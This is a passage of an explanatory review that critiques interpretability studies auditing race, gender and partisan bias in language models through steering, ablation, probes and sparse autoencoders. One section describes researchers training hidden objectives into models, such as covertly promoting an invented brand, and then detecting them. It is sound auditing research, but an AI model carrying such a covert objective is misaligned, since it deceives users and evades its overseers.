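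The average difference in activations grew from almost 0 to about 1,200 units in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal. But much of it may just reflect the activations themselves getting larger, because the difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

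As a placebo, they also compared pairs of names from the same racial group. These differences were much smaller than those between the two groups, which is good evidence that the model separates the groups and doesn't just respond to any change of name. The difference between groups may still partly reflect class or age.

### Pushes of up to 40 times the natural difference

Tripathy and Buckmann ran the steering test on 100 of the pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applications with White names. For these, they multiplied the average Black–White difference by 5 to 40 and added it to the activations. At 40 times the natural difference, steering in layers 18 to 24 reversed almost all the approvals. Steering in early or late layers had little effect.

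They then inserted the differences from late layers at layer 24. Adding 10 times the difference from layer 46 was enough to reverse every approval. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the late difference still carries information relevant to the decision. But the difference from layer 46 is about 1,200 units long, so multiplying it by 10 gives a push of about 12,000 units. That is larger than 40 times layer 24's own difference, unless that difference is longer than 300 units. The lower multiple is therefore weak evidence that the late difference is more potent.

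Changing a name shifts the activations by roughly the difference itself, and approvals barely change in the matched pairs. Adding 40 times the difference shifts them by about 40% of the size of a typical activation. If the effect is proportional to the shift, and 40 times the difference lowers the preference for approval by 4 units, then changing the name lowers it by about 0.1 units. That would change the decision only for applicants within 0.1 units of the threshold, and a bias that small could easily go unnoticed among 1,500 pairs.

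Large multiples can still show which decisions would change if the signal were much stronger, and in which layers. Evidence about ordinary decisions would require multiples close to 1, but the smallest tested was 5.

The steering placebos are less decisive than the comparison of activations. Steering with differences between names from the same group reversed far fewer approvals, but those vectors were also much shorter. If Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied every vector by the same factors, the placebos changed the activations less. Scaling every vector to the same length would be a fairer test.

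They also report that deliberate attempts to make the model discriminate often succeeded, so its equal treatment of applicants was not robust.

### Steering that works in only one direction

Pushing White-name approvals toward the Black average turned them into denials, but pushing Black-name denials toward the White average had little effect. Adding the Black direction to White-name denials or the White direction to Black-name approvals also had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a one-way bias that no output test would reveal.

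A simpler explanation for much of the pattern would be that the direction toward Black names lowers the chance of approval and the opposite direction raises it. Adding the Black direction to a denial, or the White direction to an approval, would then only reinforce the decision. The only result this doesn't explain is that denied applicants with Black names stayed denied.

Distance from the threshold could explain that asymmetry. The model denied about 73% of all applications, including many with poor credit scores. Suppose a typical approved applicant is 1 unit above the threshold and a typical denied applicant is 5 units below it. A push of 2 units toward the threshold would reverse the approval but not the denial, even though the push is equally strong in both directions. Comparing applicants who are equally far from the threshold would test this.

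The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5-14B, which also approved the two groups at equal rates. Steering that model worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering often stopped the model from giving either of the two permitted answers. These differences make it hard to draw a general conclusion about how instruction-tuned models treat Black borrowers.

### Hiring bias that appears with realistic details

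A model can also pass a matched-pair test because the test is too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race and gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the researchers averaged results across them.

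Four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points when given only basic information about the job. The researchers then added Meta's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, in favor of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every clear gap favored Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

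The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's page, even though that language could have encouraged the models to favor these groups. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

The models' reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. In one test, the researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. It accepted one of these résumés from a Black woman, describing her experience as transferable, but rejected the same résumé from a White man, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military. Claude wrote this reasoning before its decision, so it is better evidence of an unstated influence than the explanations in the medical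 study. Some of the 63 reversals could still be due to chance, since small changes to a prompt can change a close decision.

### Removing race at every layer

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from the open models. They used a separate set of invented decision scenarios to calculate the average difference in activations between Black and White applicants, and between men and women. These differences gave them one direction for race and one for gender. At every layer and token, they set the activation's position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. In early trials, setting it to zero instead worked for two of the models but badly damaged the two Gemma-3 models.

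The midpoint method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network. Before the intervention, the models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory, by up to 7.6 points. Race is a more likely explanation for this gap than the colleges' prestige, because a direction calculated from other people's stated or implied race removed most of it.

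The intervention had side effects, especially on Gemma-3-12B. That model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, and its average acceptance rate with realistic details rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks say that such changes in acceptance mainly reflect the correction of bias, but this doesn't fully explain a rise of 13.5 points. Even if the gaps for race and gender were both 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favored group would add only 12 points to the average, so the intervention must also have made this model more lenient in some other way.

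### Race directions in new tasks

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that representations of race transferred much less between tasks than the success of directions from invented scenarios suggests. They tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on short profiles of university and job applicants with names typical of Asian, Black, Latino and White people.

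The researchers looked for a race subspace, a set of directions in the model's activations that together represent an applicant's race. They trained these directions so that copying one applicant's values along them into another applicant's activation would affect the decision the same way as swapping the names. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, and copying the values in it gave the intended decision about 85% of the time.

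To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all four groups. They scored bias by taking the standard deviation of a model's decisions on the same profile with names from the four groups, multiplying it by 100 and averaging over profiles. In Gemma's admissions decisions, this score, which runs from 0 to 50, fell from 13.54 to 5.75. The acceptance rate rose from 49.75% to 62.75% for Black applicants and fell from 62% to 57.5% for White applicants.

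The researchers then used a subspace from the admissions task in three new settings. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces.

| New setting | Bias score before | Race subspace averaged | Random subspace removed | Change in acceptance from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | +21 points |

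Nguyen and Tan count hiring as a success, but removing a random subspace achieved most of the same reduction in bias. With profiles in list form, the bias score fell largely because the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation gave a score of 5.05, about as good as averaging only the race subspace. In Llama, however, averaging the race subspace raised the hiring bias score from 26.79 to 37.84, and the subspace from one task didn't usefully reduce bias in others.

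Several differences between the studies could explain why Karvonen and Marks had more success. Their models were larger, and they changed one direction per attribute at every layer and token. Nguyen and Tan changed a quarter of Gemma's dimensions at a single layer and token, just before the answer. Nguyen and Tan also trained the subspace on decisions, so it may have captured both race and how names affected answers to one prompt. A difference in means doesn't use the model's decisions, which may make it less tied to a single task.

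### What each method missed

Ahsan and Wallace's feature showed that the model linked Black identity with incarceration and cocaine use. A difference in means between Black and White patients' notes would have separated the groups without revealing those links. The feature didn't show how decisions on realistic cases would differ. Ahsan and Wallace needed matched pairs for that, and these showed that the two models were biased in opposite directions on pain medication.

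In the mortgage study, the difference in means revealed what both the matched pairs and the SAEs missed. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers for a race feature and may have failed to find one because the dictionaries had gaps, but they may also have looked at the wrong token. Ahsan and Wallace recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas the mortgage analysis focuses on the last token. A feature that is active on the name "Lakisha" could be inactive by the time the model gives its decision.

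Matched pairs revealed effects that an auditor would not have expected from any of the internal results. In the hiring study, Gemma-3-12B favored Black candidates when the prompt included realistic details, even though steering it toward the Black average in the mortgage study made it deny mortgages, which might suggest a hidden bias against Black applicants. Stating race explicitly can also reverse a bias. Gemma 2B accepted White applicants most often when given only names, but when Nguyen and Tan stated the race, it accepted 18.75% of White applicants and 57% to 71% of applicants in the other groups.

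Karvonen and Marks also looked for internal signs that could warn of bias before a realistic test revealed it. Among models that seemed fair in the simple setting, race and gender features that affected the decision appeared to be more common in those that later proved biased. They tested few models and had many ways to analyze the data, so they treat this only as a lead for further research.

### Localized and spread-out race

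Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model's representation of race may be fairly localized in simple tasks but spread out in complex ones, where it is entangled with clinical concepts. This would explain why removing one feature greatly changed the patients the model invented but had little effect on its decisions about detailed cases. A long note contains many indirect clues to race, and those clues often also have medical meaning.

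The tasks also differ in what the model has to produce. In a vignette, it has to state the patient's race, and a feature for Black identity probably makes the words "Black" and "African American" more likely. Removing the feature therefore changes the measured output almost directly. In the other tests, the case already states the patient's race and the model answers "yes" or "no". Other layers can still get the race from the text, and the removed feature is only one of many influences on the answer. This difference between the tasks could explain the results even if the model represented race the same way in both.

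Race doesn't seem to be fully localized even in vignettes. Ahsan and colleagues could reverse a patient's gender in every vignette for two diseases by changing one token's activation at a single layer, provided they doubled the activation's strength. Changing a single layer had less effect on race, and changing several neighboring layers together worked better. The task was the same in both cases, so task complexity can't explain the difference.

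Race may be "spread out" over many directions in one layer, or over many layers and tokens with only one important direction in each. The hiring results fit the second possibility, since changing a single race direction at every layer and token removed most of the bias even with realistic details. Ahsan and Wallace removed features from at most five layers, so the same information may have remained elsewhere. Applying the midpoint method to their models and notes would help settle this. If it closed the racial gap, race would not be too entangled with medicine to remove, and it would be more likely that the selected features captured too little of it or that the intervention covered too few layers.

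## What have these methods found about party politics?

Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, published two studies of partisanship in Llama-3.1-8B in 2026. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam found a partisan direction in the instruction-tuned model and used it to make the model write partisan text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared that model with its base version and concluded that tuning had cut the connection between partisan directions and the output. This conflicts with the first study, in which Tam used a partisan direction to change the same tuned model's output.

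### A partisan direction in congressional tweets

The first study used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When asked for the party of each tweet's author, the tuned model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers, but their AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 with cross-validation.

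The probe's AUC of 0.945 isn't directly comparable with the 64.4% accuracy of the model's own answers. However, the two parties' average probe scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly, which is still much better than the model did. Part of the probe's advantage comes from training on labeled tweets, which the model wasn't given. Tam doesn't report keeping each member's tweets together when splitting the data, so the probe may also have learned to recognize some members as well as their parties.

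The difference between the parties' average activations gave an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's AUC as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions, but the gap doesn't show that, because the probe is also a single direction. In the earlier example with formal and informal texts, party took up only one dimension, and the probe still did better than the difference in means because it subtracted formality. Something similar could explain the result for tweets, which differ in many ways besides party.

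### Reversed opinions and invented quotations

Tam wrote 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues, such as "Medicare for All would", and added the probe's direction to the activations at layer 18 while the model completed them. The added vector was 15% to 30% as long as the activations. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer way to provide health care when steered left, and that it would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. On a $15 minimum wage, it described an Economic Policy Institute study about higher earnings for 41 million workers when steered left, and a Cato Institute study about a cost of $1,200 per family when steered right.

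Some prompts did not follow this pattern. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right, and changed only whom it cited. It called adding justices to the Supreme Court a "grave threat" to democracy when pushed left, and argued that a court of 13 would be constitutional when pushed right, which is the opposite of the parties' usual positions. The second study acknowledges such reversals. Neither study reports how many of the 150 completions moved in the expected direction, or what a random push of the same length would do.

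The model also attributed statements to real people that Tam could not trace to them. For example, it attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman from Alabama, a claim that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20–30%. Tam concludes that the direction carries information about who speaks for which side. But the model also produced a made-up newspaper byline when Tam removed the direction. It seems to fabricate sources even when the direction isn't added, and adding it may mainly influence which sources appear.

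A few prompts had no obvious political content, so their completions come closer to showing the hidden associations an auditor is looking for. When asked for the best places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Questions about cars and home energy gave similar answers in both directions. The city lists suggest a link between parties and places, but one pair of completions could differ by chance. An auditor would need to repeat each question many times and count how often each answer appears.

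Tam argues that the model infers a user's party and reflects it back, but none of these experiments varied the user. The evidence for that claim comes from output tests, such as Törnberg and Schimmel's, in which the user states a political identity.

### Uneven results from ablation

Removing the partisan direction gave mixed results. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of a senator from Vermont. But its other outputs included claims that Medicare for All was a step back for patient care and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread across its weights, that representing partisanship may take more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what ablation removes.

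The ablation may also have been too small to affect the model's output. The second study's partisan score measures how far an activation lies along the probe's direction. The tuned model's average score on that study's prompts was 0.169, so ablation would change the score by about 0.17, whereas adding 6 units of the direction changes it by 12. The published examples don't show what the model writes without intervention, so the neutral sentence about Sanders may be its ordinary answer.

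### The same prompts before and after tuning

For the second study, Tam gave both the base and the tuned model 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters, such as the best way to cook a steak. The base model often took sides. For example, it completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and summarized the arguments.

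The partisan scores also had a narrower range in the tuned model (−0.011 to 0.388) than in the base model (−0.5 to 1.253), and their standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07. Tam concludes that tuning compressed the partisan signal.

Some of the compression may be an artifact, because Tam learned the direction from the tuned model. The probe in the formality example subtracts a text's first entry from its second, which cancels out formality. Suppose another model counts formality 1.5 times as much in the second entry. A text with a formality of 4 would then score 3 or 1 instead of 1 or −1. Scores would now vary with formality, so they would spread out even though the texts were no more partisan. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. The tuned model's spread of 0.07 is also close to the spread of tweets within each party (0.073 for Democrats and 0.097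 for Republicans), so it isn't unusually narrow.

The format of the prompts could also have contributed. Chat programs usually wrap a user's message in a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. If Tam used one for the tuned model, all 84 prompts ended with the same marker, and activations at that marker would be more alike than activations at the different last words the base model read. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that chat templates narrow what models write. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly wrote about rivers and weavers with the template, and about mirrors, currency, shadows and more without it.

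Tam then examined five features that seemed to represent political content, including one for attacks on Joe Biden and one for progressive advocacy. All five were inactive on all 84 prompts in the tuned model. This is weak evidence that tuning silenced them, because they were rarely active in the base model either. Tam lists 7 cases there out of a possible 420, and three of those were on prompts about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. In the first study, the same five features are active when the tuned model reads tweets. They are therefore still available in the tuned model, and the result shows only that these prompts didn't activate them.

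### An apparent Republican lean and its explanation

The tuned model's average score of 0.169 is on the Republican side of zero. It is even higher than the average for Republican tweets, which is 0.080. Yet the model's answers were balanced, and forced-choice questionnaires usually place models like this one on the left. To find out where the score came from, Tam used an SAE trained on the tweets to split it into three parts:

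h · w = b · w + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · w) + e · w

Here h is the activation and w is the probe's direction. The SAE's constant term is b, zᵢ is how active feature i is, dᵢ is that feature's direction, and e is the reconstruction error. The averages over the 84 prompts were:

| Part of the score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's constant term | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 | 8% |

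The constant term adds 0.114 for every prompt, whether it is about abortion or steak, so it can't indicate a political position. Tam explains that this value comes from the tweets the SAE was trained on, because the constant is roughly the center of their activations.

Democrats' tweets averaged −0.086 and Republicans' averaged 0.080, so the average for all tweets can't be 0.114. Perhaps Tam centered the tweets' scores around zero but not the prompts'. The neutral point for the prompts would then be about 0.114, and the average prompt would be only 0.055 above it. Otherwise, the constant isn't the tweets' average, and the 68% partly reflects how this SAE happens to divide activations between its constant and its features. Either way, a score above zero is not enough to call the model Republican.

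In the feature part, about 34 features pushed a typical prompt toward the Republican side by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it back by 0.191. Feature 32143 contributed about 0.03 (1.2 × 0.027), which Tam gives as 79.4% of the net push of 0.041. That percentage overstates the feature's influence, because most of the other contributions cancel out. The feature supplied about 14% of the total push toward the Republican side, though it was the largest single contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts.

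The tweets that most activate this feature share a format of numbered items, lettered points and citations, but their subjects range from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Republicans wrote 18 of the top 20. The probe could therefore learn to treat formal lists as a sign of a Republican author. Tuning taught the model to answer in formal lists, and this style raised its partisan score without any change in its politics.

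An auditor who looked only at the score would have reported a Republican bias that isn't visible in anything the model wrote. Tam found the problem by comparing the score with the text, splitting the score into parts and reading the tweets behind the largest feature. Rewriting a Democratic statement as a numbered list would test the explanation directly. If the score rises, format affects the measurement.

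### Whether tuning cut the causal path

Tam next steered both models with single features, using 12 prompts and strengths of up to 6 units. With the anti-Biden feature at full strength, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the tuned model described what the programs are designed to do. With the progressive feature, the base model called them a moral imperative, and the tuned model again wrote a neutral description. Tam concludes that, after tuning, these features no longer causally affect the text.

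The partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, and Tam concludes that the tuned model's representations still responded to steering. But adding 6 units of a direction d changes the score by 6(d · w) in any model, even an untrained one, so the equal shift provides no evidence about what the later layers do with the change.

The main reason to doubt that the path is cut is that the first study changed the tuned model's text by steering at the same layer. The second study also steered along the probe's direction as a control, but it reports only the change in score, not the text the tuned model wrote. That text would be the most useful evidence on the question. Partisan text would mean that the path is open and the single features were too weak or badly chosen, while neutral text would mean that something else about the two experiments must differ.

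Other researchers have also shifted the political output of tuned models. Gurgurov and colleagues did so by adjusting attention heads, as did Kim, Evans and Schein. Anthropic did so by adjusting single features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one dictionary on Qwen3-8B and the same tuned Llama model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reserved some features for each. One of the Llama features was for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, and the text stayed coherent across 30 prompts. The feature concerns national pride rather than party, and it didn't appear every time they trained the dictionary, but it shows that a single feature can override this tuned model's balanced style.

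### Dose, prompt format and dictionary

The simplest explanation for the neutral text is that the pushes were too weak. Tam scaled the pushes to the length of the activations in the first study but used fixed units in the second, without reporting how long the activations were. Fixed units can mislead because activation lengths differ between models. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used a strength of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model to get the same relative push.

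A push of 6 units is 30% of the activations' length if the activations at layer 18 are 20 units long, and 15% if they are 40 units long. These percentages match the strongest and weakest pushes in the first study, so the total pushes may have been similar. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used larger pushes, of 8 to 14 units, to steer a Llama model with single features.

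The pushes differed much more along the partisan direction. Adding six units of the probe's direction moved the score by 12, but adding six units of the most effective feature moved it by only 1.46. The cosine between the two directions is therefore 1.46/12 ≈ 0.12, so only about 0.7 of the feature's 6 units went in the partisan direction. With activations 20 units long, even the weakest push in the first study would have been 3 units, about four times the feature's push in that direction. The small size of the feature's partisan push is therefore a plausible explanation for the neutral text.

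However, all of these pushes were large compared with the natural difference between the parties. Average Republican and Democratic tweets are 0.166 apart on the partisan score. If the tweets and the steering results use the same scale, 1.46 is almost nine times that difference, and the first study's 3-unit push is about 36 times. The tuned model's answers may change little under pushes several times the natural difference but shift under much larger ones. In that case, the direction can still influence the model's answers, but we would have little evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

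Prompt format is another possible explanation. The completions in the first study read like newspaper articles, with bylines and radio listings, while the tuned model's answers in the second read like a chatbot's. Neither study reports whether it used a chat template. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) removed the template from eight tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B. When asked about themselves, the models added disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in 53% of answers with the template and 36% without it. Without the template, their average activations were closer to the base model's than to their own with the template. If only the second study used a template, the two experiments tested the tuned model in quite different states.

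Tam's SAE may also have been a poor match for a chatbot. It learned its features from tweets, so they represent ways politicians write and might have little to do with how a tuned model decides whether to take a side. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found a similar problem with refusals. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, one using web text and the other using conversations, and tried to reconstruct the direction that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A single feature from the conversation SAE did about as well as 32 from the web SAE, and removing it prevented refusals more effectively. The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or the tuned model.

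Even with a better dictionary, researchers may fail to pick the right features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that detect whether a question can be answered. Some worked well across datasets, but the standard search failed to find them. Tam ranked features by how well they separated the parties' tweets, and that ranking could likewise miss features that matter in conversation.

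These explanations can all be true at once, and one experiment could separate them. It would steer the tuned model along the probe's direction, the tweet features and features from a chat dictionary, with and without a template. All the steering vectors would have the same length, and random directions would serve as a control. Until someone runs this experiment, concluding that tuning made the model harder to steer is safer than concluding that tuning cut the path from these directions to the model's output.

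### A shared dictionary and a residual one

Tam's SAE covered only one model, so it couldn't show whether a political feature is unusual or common to most models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to distinguish the two cases. They train one large dictionary on several reference models reading the same text and label its features once. For each new model, they learn a linear map that predicts its activations from the shared features, then train a second, smaller dictionary on the residual, the part of the activations that the shared features don't predict.

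Suppose a new model has the activation (3, 4, 2), and the shared dictionary predicts (3, 4, 0) from how the reference models represent the same text. The residual is (0, 0, 2). The second dictionary learns only from residuals like this one, so its features aren't taken up by ideas the models share.

Wu and Che used five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2. They trained one shared dictionary without Mistral and another without Qwen, then audited each omitted model as if it were new.

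### Planted objectives

To test the method, Wu and Che trained three hidden objectives into each of the two audited models, making six cases. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to defend the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, and to insert praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each case, they ranked the features of the residual dictionary by how much more active each was in answers that showed the objective than in ordinary answers. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six cases, and did so again when they repeated the training from different random starts.

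Planted cases let researchers estimate how often a method misses a link, and compare methods, because they know the link is there. If an audit of an ordinary model finds no link between a party and dishonesty, they can't tell whether the link doesn't exist or the method missed it. On the Mistral cases, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary trained on Mistral and Llama together.

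That comparison may also favor the residual dictionary because of its training data. Wu and Che trained it on the same answers they wanted to explain, about 17,000 tokens in one case. The other two dictionaries each needed 400 million tokens, presumably mostly general text. A dictionary trained only on answers about mousse and similar control answers is likely to devote features to mousse, even if what the models share isn't subtracted first. Training an ordinary SAE on the same answers would show how much the subtraction helps.

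The task was also easier than a real audit, because Wu and Che already knew which prompts would reveal each objective, and a simple word count might have found "Lunaria Mousse". Six successes are a small sample. Even if the cases were independent, a method that misses 39% of objectives would succeed in all six about 5% of the time. Some feature always ranks first, so the test should include models with nothing planted in them, to show how convincing a false lead can look.

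Wu and Che then suppressed the six features that best distinguished each objective while the model was writing. The objective disappeared from all the answers, and the controls stayed at zero. But the controls measured only whether the objective appeared in ordinary answers, where it had never appeared before, so they would not reveal other damage. Wu and Che note that the intervention can make answers generic, and a generic answer would also leave out the objective.

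When researchers know the right answers in advance, they can check a method for false alarms as well as misses. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their dictionary on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts. Reserving features for each model helped the dictionary recover more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also wrongly labeled more shared concepts as exclusive. No one in these studies planted a social or political association in a model. A next test could train a model to link one party with dishonesty, at several strengths, and find the weakest link each method can detect.

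### Public order in Qwen-2.5

Wu and Che also looked for political differences that nobody had planted. They compared 96 political answers from Qwen-2.5 with 96 answers on neutral institutional topics and ranked the residual features as before. The top-ranked features formed a cluster about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, election irregularities, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. None of these features is about a particular party, but parties often disagree about how to balance public order and individual rights.

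They tested the cluster by suppressing it while Qwen answered two sets of 20 prompts, 50 times per prompt. In the first set, the share of political questions that Qwen refused to engage with fell from 100% to 64%. In the second, the share of answers on social issues that argued from law and order instead of individual rights fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 control prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unchanged, so suppressing the cluster didn't simply break the model.

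These controls don't show that the effect is specific to the cluster. Both rates started at 100%, so any disturbance of Qwen's political answers could only lower them. Wu and Che don't report results for a random direction of the same length, which would be the most useful comparison. Qwen also already behaved this way on every political prompt they tried, so they had no nearby topic on which its behavior should have stayed the same. The drops are large enough to make a real effect plausible, but we can't tell how much a different push would have lowered the rates.

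It is less clear whether the cluster is distinctive to Qwen. The shared dictionary left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, so the residual must contain plenty that is ordinary. Mistral's residual also had features about denying protest permits in the name of public order and presenting surveillance as a response to terrorism. Wu and Che describe Qwen's cluster as similar in structure but different in framing, and they limit the finding to a comparison with four Western-trained models. If the reference group included other Chinese models, the shared dictionary might capture the cluster.

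Jiralerspong and Bricken found a more specific political feature, alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in the newer Qwen3-8B. Without steering, the model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced text resembling propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. The feature appeared in every dictionary they trained, and steering along it had almost no effect in Llama. Earlier research had led them to expect something like it, so the result is better evidence that a feature can control a known political behavior than that the method can find unknown ones.

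## Does a stronger internal association predict a larger effect on behavior?

An auditor who can't run steering or ablation tests may still hope to use the strength of an internal association as a warning of biased behavior. If one model links women with low-paid work more strongly than another does, it might also treat women worse when it screens job applicants. Researchers usually test this by correlating a score for the association with a score for biased behavior. They often call the association intrinsic bias and the behavior extrinsic bias. Abramski and colleagues point out that these terms describe where a bias appears, not how openly a model expresses it. An association that shows up only indirectly, in how a model pairs words, is still extrinsic because it appears in the output.

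### Word embeddings and the systems built on them

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in systems that used the embeddings. To get a range of scores, they made versions of each embedding with more or less bias by removing sentences from the training text or moving word vectors closer together or farther apart. They then trained new systems on each version, some to work out which person a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

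The link was clearest in the pronoun task, where there was a moderate positive correlation for word2vec embeddings but none for fastText, which also uses parts of words. In the English hate speech task, one measure of bias rose with the WEAT score when the researchers moved vectors, but fell as the score rose when they removed sentences. The two trends canceled out in the combined data.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that most of these comparisons paired measures of different biases. The WEAT lists covered topics such as math, art and family, while the pronoun test, WinoBias, is about jobs. In one WinoBias sentence, a physician hired a secretary because "he" had too many clients, and a biased system is more likely to link the pronoun to the physician when it is "he" than when it is "she".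 Katô and Miyao took their WEAT words from WinoBias and compared 45 embeddings. The correlation between WEAT and WinoBias scores was 0.83 to 0.91 with the matched words and −0.22 to 0.11 with the standard lists.

These comparisons differed in more than their WEAT words. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken, so those embeddings differed mainly in how they linked jobs with gender. The other embeddings differed mainly in links such as math with gender, which were less likely to affect the pronoun systems. The result is good evidence that altering an association can alter behavior that depends on the same words, but the correlation might be lower among embeddings that were not altered deliberately.

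Matching the words did little for hate speech detection, where the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task requires a system to link one word with another, much as the WEAT does, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. Both studies used static embeddings, so they don't show how well an association in a chatbot's activations predicts its decisions. They are mainly useful today as a warning about mismatched tests.

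### Angles between concepts in BiasLens

BiasLens applies the comparison of angles to language models. Each score requires a target concept, such as doctor, and two reference concepts, such as male and female. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, report that these scores have a rank correlation above 0.85 with traditional measures of bias.

1. For each concept, the researchers train a probe at every layer to separate 150 sentences about the concept, written by GPT-4o, from 150 random sentences from the web. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the concept's direction.
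2. They give the model a short prompt, such as "Identified as", and steer it along the concept's direction at every layer until each probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. They run the final layer's activation through a sparse autoencoder before and after steering, scale both lists of feature activations to a standard length, and subtract the first from the second. The result is the concept's vector.
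4. They compare the three concepts' vectors:

score = |cos(target, reference 1) − cos(target, reference 2)|

If the vector for doctor has a cosine of 0.60 with male and 0.48 with female, the score is the absolute difference, 0.12. Swapping the two cosines gives the same score, so it doesn't show which gender the model links more closely with doctors. The very strong steering in step 2 may also produce unnatural activations.

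Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with six other measures:

| Model | F1 gap | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness | SEAT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Only 4 of the 18 correlations are above 0.85, and two are strongly negative. The first four columns come from a task where the models classified film and restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The F1 gap, for example, is the difference in how well a model classifies the two kinds of review.

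### What six concepts can support

Each correlation in those four columns is based on only six target concepts: acting, comedy, music, food, price and service. The reference concepts were positive and negative sentiment, so none of these results is about a social group.

With six concepts, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/35

where d is the difference between a concept's ranks on the two measures. In Gemma-2-2B, BiasLens and the F1 gap rank the concepts almost identically, with only comedy and service swapped. That makes Σd² = 2 and ρ = 33/35 ≈ 0.94. Six of the 720 possible orders give a correlation at least this high, so chance would produce one about 0.8% of the time, or 1.7% if we also count equally strong negative correlations.

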